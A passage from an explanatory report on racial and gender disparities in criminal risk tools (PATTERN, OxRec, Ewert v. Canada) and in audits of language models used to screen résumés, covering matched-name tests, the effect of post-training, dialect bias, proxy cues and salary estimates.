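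Arnold and colleagues subtracted the race-related part of each input and refit the score. This removed the gap, and the score's mean squared error (a measure of how far predictions are from outcomes) fell by 12.1%, which they call a rare "free lunch". But the whole gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the racial gap then made the score slightly less accurate.

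These results assume that judges are assigned to cases effectively at random and that they affect misconduct only through the decision to release. They also assume that the trend across judges continues up to a release rate of 100%, which no judge reaches, although some release 85% or more. The city's data support random assignment fairly well. The extrapolation to 100% is harder to check, but several versions of it gave similar results.

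A more basic problem is that comparing people with the same eventual outcome means comparing error rates, so the objections to using error rates to measure discrimination apply here too. The 2024 paper's conventional score averaged 31% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants, while the 2021 estimates of true misconduct potential were 34.6% and 43.6%. The score therefore underestimates risk by more for Black defendants than for white defendants if it is judged by calibration, but it discriminates against Black defendants if people with equal misconduct potential are compared.

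Label bias makes this harder to resolve because the method fills in missing outcomes but still counts a new arrest as misconduct. Somewhat reassuringly, Arnold and colleagues report similar results for their corrected score when they count only missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol.

### PATTERN in the federal prisons

Most federal prisoners are eventually released, so a risk score for prisoners largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes. One such score, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), informs early release rather than the sentence. Under the First Step Act of 2018, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those whom PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can earn 15. Over two years, the difference is about four months. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) set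 up a dedicated office to manage the credits.

PATTERN has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. Age and criminal history dominate the general version for men. Being under 26 adds 35 points and the longest criminal record adds 40, while the low-risk category ends at 39 points. The shortest category of criminal record adds no points, and 12% of Black men fall into it, compared with 33% of white men.

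The First Step Act requires a review of its risk assessment tool every year. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. General recidivism means a return to federal custody or any new arrest, except for most traffic offences, within three years of release. The tool's AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776. The table compares each group with white people of the same sex who had the same score.

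| Difference from white people with the same score, in percentage points | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 (n.s.) |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9 (n.s.) | −2.1 (n.s.) | −3.3 (n.s.) |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +2.2 (n.s.) |

A minus sign means that PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to white people, and n.s. means not statistically significant. Black women, for example, had almost the same average general score as white women (20.5 and 20.3), but 26.6% of Black women reoffended by this measure, compared with 34.2% of white women. The general tool underpredicts risk for Native Americans relative to white people. More than half of the Native American men it placed in the two lower risk categories had a new arrest or returned to custody.

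Label bias could distort these numbers. If police arrest Black people more readily for minor offences, Black people's true reoffending is lower than it appears in the records, and the general tool overpredicts their risk by more than the table shows. If violent arrests are biased in the same way, the violent tool underpredicts their risk by less than the table shows.

PATTERN is harder to defend than COMPAS in one respect. A higher-risk label from COMPAS was about equally predictive for Black and white defendants, but among men whom PATTERN's general tool placed in the two higher categories, 66% of Black men and 72% of white men reoffended. The false positive rates were 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. Under Chouldechova's formula, the difference in base rates explains only about a quarter to a half of this 22-point gap, whereas it explained most of the gap for COMPAS.

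Revisions so far have not fixed the tool's racial differences. The first official review, in January 2021, found mistakes in how the designers had coded and scored the items. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) presented a rebuilt version, 1.3, which the Department of Justice adopted in April 2022. According to the National Institute of Justice, the rebuild neither worsened nor fixed the racial differences in the original.

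In the same month, the attorney general changed the cutoffs between risk categories. This narrowed the racial gap in who falls into which category, but it could not change what a given score means. Between the 2018 and 2019 release groups, overprediction on the general tool grew for Black men and for Black women, from 6.9 to 7.9 points for the women. For Hispanic men, it fell from about 6 points to just over 4.

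The Bureau of Prisons began work in 2023 on replacing rearrest with reconviction as the outcome its risk score predicts, and in August 2024 the National Institute of Justice could not say when the data would be ready. Reconviction would leave out arrests that did not lead to a conviction. But it would also reflect decisions by prosecutors and courts, so at best it would only partly correct label bias.

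Everyone in these reviews left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020. The reviewers calculated the scores afterwards from prison records, so the results show how well the formula predicts but not what happened once staff began to use it.

### Instruments used far from where they were built

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered risk tools whose accuracy for Indigenous prisoners nobody had adequately checked, whereas PATTERN's reviewers know the direction of its errors. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a life sentence, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used. The service relied on such tools for matters like security classification and parole, so the case concerned custody and release rather than sentencing.

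The majority held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be less valid for Indigenous people, but kept using them without doing the necessary research. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not find that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. PATTERN's results for Native Americans suggest that it is hard to predict whether an inaccurate tool will overstate or understate a group's risk.

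Dutch probation staff used OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending within two years, about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Unlike PATTERN, OxRec can inform sentences. Its percentage and risk category appear automatically in the reports that probation officers write for prosecutors and judges, who may also use those reports to set conditions such as treatment. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) found 97 published court judgments that referred to an OxRec estimate.

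The developers had fitted the formula to Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch service applied it to suspects and to convicted people who had never been in prison. It also defined 11 of the 13 variables differently, for example by counting unpaid volunteering as work. In a validation study in the Netherlands, the AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. In response, the developers lowered everyone's estimate in the same way but kept the Swedish weights.

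The software also contained errors from its introduction in 2018. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and entered an incorrect weight for drug problems. The inspectorate took every possible combination of inputs and calculated OxRec's results with and without the software and design faults. For general reoffending, the faults put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong risk category, 14% too low and 7% too high. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the share of real defendants placed in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

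The Dutch version does not ask about migration background, which was a variable in the Swedish version, but its formula still includes it. Every person receives 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, because migrants made up that share of the Swedish prisoners. The variable therefore affects everyone's score equally, but the other weights are unchanged, including those for income and a neighbourhood score, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes as likely proxies for race or nationality.

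The law professor Gijs van Dijck had warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The responsible minister replied that it captured socio-economic status rather than ethnicity, and the probation service argued that it moved the estimate by only 0 to 2% on average. As *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* points out, such a small effect weakens the case for keeping the variable. Dutch equality rules allow a likely proxy only under strict conditions, including that it substantially improves the tool's quality, which a variable with so little effect is unlikely to do. The probation service had never compared OxRec's accuracy with and without the two proxies.

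The inspectorate also did not measure whether OxRec overpredicts or underpredicts for people with a migration background, or how its errors affected sentences. Its findings establish a risk of discrimination but not its size. The probation service has since paused the tool and plans to bring it back after repairs. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government said that the repair programme includes research into possibly discriminatory elements.

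## Matched-application tests of language models

Researchers can give a language model the same résumé twice for the same vacancy, change only the name, and see whether the answer changes. If they send each application as a separate request, the model has no access to the previous one. An employer would notice two identical résumés under different names, so researchers who test employers have to send varied applications and compare averages.

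### How the test works

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, from firms like those Kline and colleagues had tested. For each advertisement they invented four candidates, with schools, grades and past employers, and made two copies of each profile, one with a distinctively white name and the other with a distinctively Black one. Each model judged all 48,048 profiles one at a time and was set to always give its most probable answer, so that random variation would not look like an effect of the name.

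GPT-3.5-turbo's callback gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names rests on its 1,396 discordant pairs, which split 953 to 443. McNemar's test checks whether a split this uneven could be luck. If race made no difference to the model, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, heads should come up about 698 times, give or take 19. The white name won 953 times, which is 255 more than expected, or nearly 14 times the usual margin. If b is the number of pairs that favour the white name and c the number that favour the Black name, the test statistic is:

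χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo this is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Luck alone would push it above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

The formula treats every pair as independent, which isn't quite right because four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap on 2,000 random resamples of whole advertisements to account for this. The resulting range was 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the finding holds.

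This gap is hard to compare with the similar one at large US employers because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of the applications, while the employers contacted about a quarter. The model's impact ratio of about 0.98 is closer to equality than the employers' 0.92, but it rejected applications with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names (roughly 10% against 8%). An employer with 400 applicants and ten interview slots would need a much stricter cutoff, and the gap might be quite different there.

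The callback gap also measures only the tilt between groups, and not how often a name matters. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. But they split 1,382 to 1,421, so χ² is about 0.5 and there is no significant gap. Google's Gemma-4-31B had only 547 discordant pairs, but these split 193 to 354 in favour of Black names, which is highly significant. An applicant screened by GPT-oss-120b was about five times as likely to get a different answer under the other name, and yet only Gemma shows racial bias on this test. (Some of these differences may come from leftover randomness in the software rather than from the names.)

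### The change of direction

In an early audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers that some matching software compares. They put 120 names on more than 500 résumés in nine occupations and checked which groups were overrepresented among the closest matches. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in 11.1%. Black male names fared worst. Because these percentages count tests, they show how consistent the bias was but not how large.

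The result also depended on how Wilson and Caliskan matched names by frequency. Some names are much more common than others in the text that models learn from, and a different matching rule could change whether white or Black names were favored in most tests.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They assigned names and qualifications at random instead of building pairs, which works equally well in a sample this large. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The overall difference between Black and white candidates was only 0.07 points because the results for Black women and Black men nearly cancelled out.

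Differences this small can still matter at a cutoff. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of 0.3 points would result if about 6% of Black men's résumés scored one step lower. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of similar white men, while Black women's would be 1.7 points higher and white women's 1.4 points higher. The researchers later added four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). Their own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than white men.

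Gao and colleagues found a clearer reversal. Of the fourteen models they tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. The table shows which group each model favoured and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Released | Share advanced | Race gap favours | Gender gap favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 91% | White names, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 25% | n.s. | Women, 5.80 |
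| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | 48% | Black names, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 42% | Black names, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | November 2024 | 52% | n.s. | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (Google) | June 2025 | 40% | Black names, 0.37* | n.s. |
| GPT-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 13% | n.s. | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | August 2025 | 44% | Black names, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
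| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | October 2025 | 46% | Black names, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast (xAI) | November 2025 | 58% | Black names, 0.40* | No data |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 49% | Black names, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 78% | n.s. | n.s. |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | March 2026 | 53% | Black names, 0.67 | Women, 0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | 65% | Black names, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

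Here n.s. means not statistically significant, and an asterisk marks a gap that loses significance after a correction for the number of models tested. The shares advanced come from the race test. (Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before its actual release.)

Most of these gaps are small. The largest racial gap, for Llama-3.1-8B, gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women is the exception. That model advanced so few applicants that a gap of 5.8 points gives a ratio of about 0.8, the level regulators treat as a warning sign. A preference for Black or female names is still disparate treatment, since the law protects white and male applicants too.

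OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black names and then to no measurable gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then got closer to neutral as their methods matured. Three models from one company are weak evidence for this, and GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

### Before and after post-training

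Post-training is the most commonly suspected cause of the reversal. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They hypothesised, without direct evidence, that this came from efforts to correct bias during post-training.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, got closer to a causal test. They asked 29 models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. Each résumé had a section that stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The two candidates also had different qualifications, so the researchers could not simply count discordant pairs. Instead they estimated how much weight each model gave to every difference between the candidates:

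log(odds of choosing A over B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

Across the 20 post-trained models, being a woman had a weight of 0.119, which multiplies the odds of selection by e^0.119, or 1.13. Wang and colleagues therefore report that the models selected women 13% more often. Given an equally qualified man and woman, the model would choose the woman about 53 times in 100. The models selected Black candidates 8% more often than white ones (about 52 times in 100) and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones (about 48 times in 100).

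Wang and colleagues equate the advantage for women with roughly one more year of education. This comparison makes the advantage sound large because the models gave education little weight. A year of work experience had a weight of 0.52, so the advantage is also equivalent to less than three months of experience.

For ten of the models, the developers had also published the base version, which had not been post-trained. The table compares the two versions, with the estimated weights converted into differences in how often the models selected one candidate over an otherwise identical one.

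| Difference between candidates | Before post-training | After post-training | Growth in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 2.6% more often | 13% more often | 396% |
| Black rather than white | 1.9% more often | 10% more often | 413% |
| Disabled rather than non-disabled | 3.4% less often | 8.3% less often | 152% |
| One more year of work experience | 10% more often | 49% more often | 326% |

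This is good evidence that post-training causes the change, because the two versions of a model share the same architecture and, in nearly every case, the same earlier training. It doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible.

The last row of the table, however, suggests that the demographic effects may have grown largely because post-training made the models respond to the contents of the résumés. The base models chose almost at random, and little on the résumé affected their choices. Post-training increased the weight on every qualification by between 235% and 352%. Measured in years of work experience, the advantage for women rose only from 0.27 to 0.32, and the disability penalty fell from 0.37 to 0.22. A disabled candidate competing with an equally qualified rival is still worse off than before post-training.

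The effect of disability also differs in direction from those of race and gender, and Wang and colleagues offer a three-part explanation. The first part concerns qualifications. After post-training, the models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates extra credit for the same skills, but penalised them more when they had no work experience. Disabled candidates got the least extra credit, which added 0.037 to their log odds at average qualifications, compared with 0.061 for Black candidates and 0.140 for women.

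Olmo-3 is the only model family in the sample with fully public training data, so Wang and colleagues also searched the 110,295 safety examples used in its post-training. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was larger among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, where disability had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race.

The researchers also changed one label in an otherwise identical prompt, for instance from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this shifted the model's internal activations towards choosing that candidate. At the last layer of Olmo-3-32B, post-training had made this shift more favourable to women (+0.27) and Black candidates (+0.44) but slightly less favourable to disabled candidates (−0.08).

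The explanation is plausible but unproven. Wang and colleagues did not test whether retraining a model on more material about disability would shrink the penalty, and the difference in raw mentions is small. The penalty is also less consistent than the other effects. Every post-trained model favoured women, but some favoured disabled candidates.

### Why the audits disagree

The release date explains less than Gao and colleagues' table suggests, because audits of GPT-3.5 disagree with one another. The model favoured white names and men in Gao and colleagues' test but scored women higher in An and colleagues' test. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an earlier version of the study above by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, found that it gave slightly higher ratings to both women and minorities who applied for teaching jobs. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice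 is a matter of concern* describes two more studies of the same version of GPT-3.5, one that found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening and one that found none.

Gao and colleagues' panel includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the starting point of the reversal they report depends on how they phrased the question. Their finding that newer models rarely favour white names has broader support, although the 2024 models that gave lower scores to Black men in the study by An and colleagues don't fit it well.

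Whether a model favors men or women can depend on the outcome measured. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini advanced women 1.85 points more often than men. When Keita and colleagues asked it to act as a recruiter and estimate salaries, its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. All five models they tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) gave men higher estimates, by 1% to 3%.

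Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions used descriptions like "decisive" and the female versions used ones like "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. The models might also be predicting what employers actually pay, and so reproducing an existing pay gap, but an employer who based an offer on the estimate would still pass that gap on.

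Explicit labels seem to have stronger effects than names. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine models compare equally qualified candidates, with the option of declining to choose. The models generally declined less often when an award or membership stated the candidate's race and gender than when only a name suggested them. With explicit signals, they wrongly preferred white men in 14% of comparisons and the other groups in 24% on average. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also identified the explicit label as the main cause of the gaps in six open models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. This may be why stated identity produces differences of around 10% in Wang and colleagues' study, while most name effects in Gao and colleagues' study are about a percentage point or less.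 Those two studies also used different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

The wording of the job advertisement in the prompt can also affect scores. In *Linguistic Triggers*, advertisements in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered women's scores, and cooperative language partly reversed the effect. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, found very little racial or gender bias, even with casual prompts and mentions of "culture fit". But a casual prompt led to a modest preference for candidates who seemed more experienced.

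Results also vary with the job and the country. Wang and Wu (2024) found in *JobFair* that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was worst in healthcare. The Register (2025) reported on a study in which mid-sized open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, tended to favour men over equally qualified women for jobs advertised in India. Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B slightly favoured women for jobs in the United States.

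Some researchers suspect that the format of the question explains many of these conflicts. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage but did not find it.

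### What the tests can miss

Keita and colleagues cite research showing that names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a gap between white and Black names may partly reflect social class. This matters for language models because *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models had less racial and gender bias but still had a significant bias related to educational background. Stating race outright avoids the problem, but few real applicants state their race on a résumé.

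A model may also fail to connect the name with a group, in which case the test measures nothing. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking the eight models they tested to identify each candidate's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

Invented résumés don't represent a real applicant pool. Gaebler and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real, unaltered applications to a Texas school district. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating of 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often got at least a 4. The shares getting at least a 3 were almost the same. These comparisons mix the model's treatment of race with real differences between applicants, and the sample was too small for precise estimates. A matched test isolates that treatment, but it can't predict what share of each group an employer would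 interview.

A test that changes only the names on applications can also miss discrimination through proxies. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deletes names before scoring would pass such a test, even if it marked people down for other details that reveal their race.

Another limitation is that a model choosing at random will pass any test for bias. Castleman and colleagues therefore measured whether models can recognise the better candidate. They built résumés that met a job's requirements, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so that one candidate in each pair was clearly stronger. The table shows how often some of the models chose correctly. The ranges reflect differences between résumés written by Claude and those written by Gemini.

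| Model | Correct when one qualification differs | Correct when three differ | Declined to choose between equals (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

In most errors, the model failed to choose a candidate rather than choosing the weaker one. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors. It also has the largest racial gap among the models Gao and colleagues tested, so that gap comes from a model that few employers should trust to screen applicants. Larger models did better, but accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés from an online forum.

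When Castleman and colleagues forced language models to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models generally selected white men least often. The gaps were negligible for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, even though it was the most accurate model in the study.

The answer format affects how well a test can detect either kind of problem. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés with known differences in qualifications, which 15 experts had reviewed. Numerical scores generally reflected those differences better than pass-or-fail decisions, so the one-word answers in Gao and colleagues' test may be a fairly coarse measure. When the models compared two résumés, their choice depended partly on the order in which they saw them. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with protected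 castes.

In the most careful of the recent audits, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. To check that their method could detect bias, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated an added disparity of 0.5 at 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.1 or less from zero.

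None of the 36 planned comparisons found a significant gap after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the difference in callbacks between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Black names got ratings 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this was not significant after the correction. In rankings of four candidates, the first one listed gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the data can't establish that the two effects differ.

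Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the simplest side-by-side test is uninformative. The models returned a tie every time they ranked one application under four names. They also returned a tie when the four copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence of a concealed racial preference. When the researchers asked the models what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The share fell to 2% in a version where the applications differed in quality and the racial comparison was harder to see. The study's ranking results come from this version.

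The hiring test used 12 basic profiles, each submitted under 40 different full names, and the name almost never changed a yes-or-no decision. The names may not have influenced the models, or, with only 12 profiles, there may have been few candidates close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision.

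## Tests with indirect cues, realistic context and stated reasons

A language model that ignores names may still respond to the many other signs of race or sex in an application, such as the grammar of a cover letter or the hobbies listed on a résumé. These signs remain when an employer deletes the applicant's name.

### Dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models judge speakers of African American English and of standard American English. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into the standard form, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular word. No prompt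 mentioned race. Because speakers of the two dialects also tend to write about different subjects, the researchers repeated the test with tweets that were not translations of each other and found similar results.

The researchers tested twelve versions of five models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the employment test, the possible continuations were occupations. The models linked standard English most strongly with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, most of which require a degree, and African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the link with African American English explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

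Two further tests imitated trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Both gaps appeared in every model on which the tests could be run, except that T5, an older Google model, did not show the death-penalty gap.

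This is good evidence that the models associated the dialect with low status and crime. Hofmann and colleagues also tried Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general dislike of dialects or mistakes could not explain the results. But the percentages are weak evidence about real courts, because no court decides a murder case on one tweet, and a model given no other facts can judge only by the dialect. Few people write résumés in dialect, so the risk is greater where software reads interview transcripts, social media posts or a defendant's own statement.

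In the one comparison available, post-training did not remove prejudice against African American English. Unlike its predecessor GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback. When prompts named African Americans, the average favorability of the words the models associated with them rose from 0.2 for GPT-3 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. The words associated with the dialect stayed at about −1. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism but give models no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites later evidence that reward models, which grade a model's answers during post-training, often give lower scores to text in African American English. If so, post-training could reinforce the prejudice.

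Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated part of the work on three models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model rated the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When given one tweet at a time, the models generally rated African American English lower on traits such as intelligence and higher on traits such as rudeness. The gap was among the largest for articulateness, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and close to zero for determination.

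Most gaps grew when the models rated both tweets side by side. The average increase was 52% for DeepSeek-V3, but other versions of Llama did not show this pattern consistently. This matters for hiring because software often has to rank applicants against each other. The study measured traits rather than jobs or verdicts, so it shows that the stereotypes persist in models newer than GPT-4, but not whether biased decisions do.

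### Languages and hobbies

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 4,100 résumés without names. The researchers took 100 real job advertisements from Singapore and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write one résumé for each. They then made 40 more versions of each résumé that differed only in a short final section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. These versions represented men and women who were Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. One Malay man's résumé, for instance, lists English and Malay as his languages, the martial art silat, and helping with crowd control at Friday prayers.

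The models could identify both traits from this section. Their F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were at least 0.93 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone. Its gender score with languages was 0.47, the same as with no final section. Adding activities raised that score to 0.77, adding volunteering raised it to 0.86, and adding hobbies raised it to 0.98. So an employer could delete any one of these items and still leave enough for a fairly good guess. The 32 volunteers who read some of the résumés did about as well as the models.

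Tan and colleagues then asked the models to choose between each version and the plain résumé and, in a separate test, to score every version from 1 to 100. Chinese men ranked first most often in both tests. Chinese and Caucasian versions generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. In the scoring test, men ranked about one place out of eight above women of the same ethnicity. In the direct choices, men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but below women among Malay and Indian candidates.

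The final section affected the scores far more than these gaps suggest. All 41 versions for a job had the same qualifications, so they should have tied for the top score, but on average a group reached it for only about 30% of the jobs.

Some of these details may be relevant to the work. A robotics club may suggest technical ability, and Mandarin is useful in a country where about three-quarters of the population is Chinese. Tan and colleagues excluded advertisements that required a particular language, and they found a similar ranking in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. When the stated language was the only difference, the Chinese version was still chosen most often in all four models they checked. This shows that language alone can produce a gap, but not that favouring Mandarin was unjustified.

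Social class may also affect the results, since the Caucasian versions mention sailing, dressage and two extra European languages. The study is therefore better evidence that proxies remain after names are removed than that the models prefer one ethnicity to another, although a Malay applicant can miss the shortlist either way.

### Names, wording and pay

People also describe themselves differently, and a model may respond to the description rather than the name. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each sex in six ethnic groups. The male versions had the higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of five models and two recruiter roles, by $756 to $2,715 a year (0.98% to 2.82%). The difference came partly from wording, such as "technical lead" in a male version and "people manager" in a female one.

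To separate the effect of identity from that of wording, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and also paired the male name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and the female ones with the male wording. The two effects then add up to the total gap. The table shows the results for models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, with positive numbers favouring the male version.

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Total | Share due to name, title and pronouns |
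|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% | 59% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% | 36% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | 1.03% | 0.62% | No significant effect |

When the models played a senior expert, the wording still raised estimates in all four, but the male name, title and pronouns raised them only in Llama, where they accounted for 54% of the gap. These shares are rough because the test used only 300 résumés.

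The effect of wording is harder to classify as discrimination than the effect of a name. "Technical lead" could describe a better-paid role than "people manager", so a model might reasonably assign it a higher salary. But if women and men with the same experience tend to describe it in different words, this still has a disparate impact on women.

These findings seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' test, in which most of the recent models gave women a small advantage. For GPT-4o-mini, the two results are compatible, because only the wording raised its estimates for the male versions, and Gao and colleagues changed only the name.

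DeepSeek's results are harder to explain, because identity alone raised its salary estimates for men, but DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women more often in Gao and colleagues' test. The two studies may have used different versions. A single model could also produce both results if post-training made it less likely to reject women but its salary estimates still reflected the existing pay gap. An employer using such a model for both tasks might interview slightly more women but offer them slightly lower salaries.

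When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary only on the name, while still showing them the full résumé, the pay gap between the sexes widened in eight of the ten combinations. For DeepSeek acting as an ordinary recruiter, it rose from $1,924 to $3,486. This suggests that the models associate sex with pay more strongly than their usual estimates show.

### Company details and selective hiring

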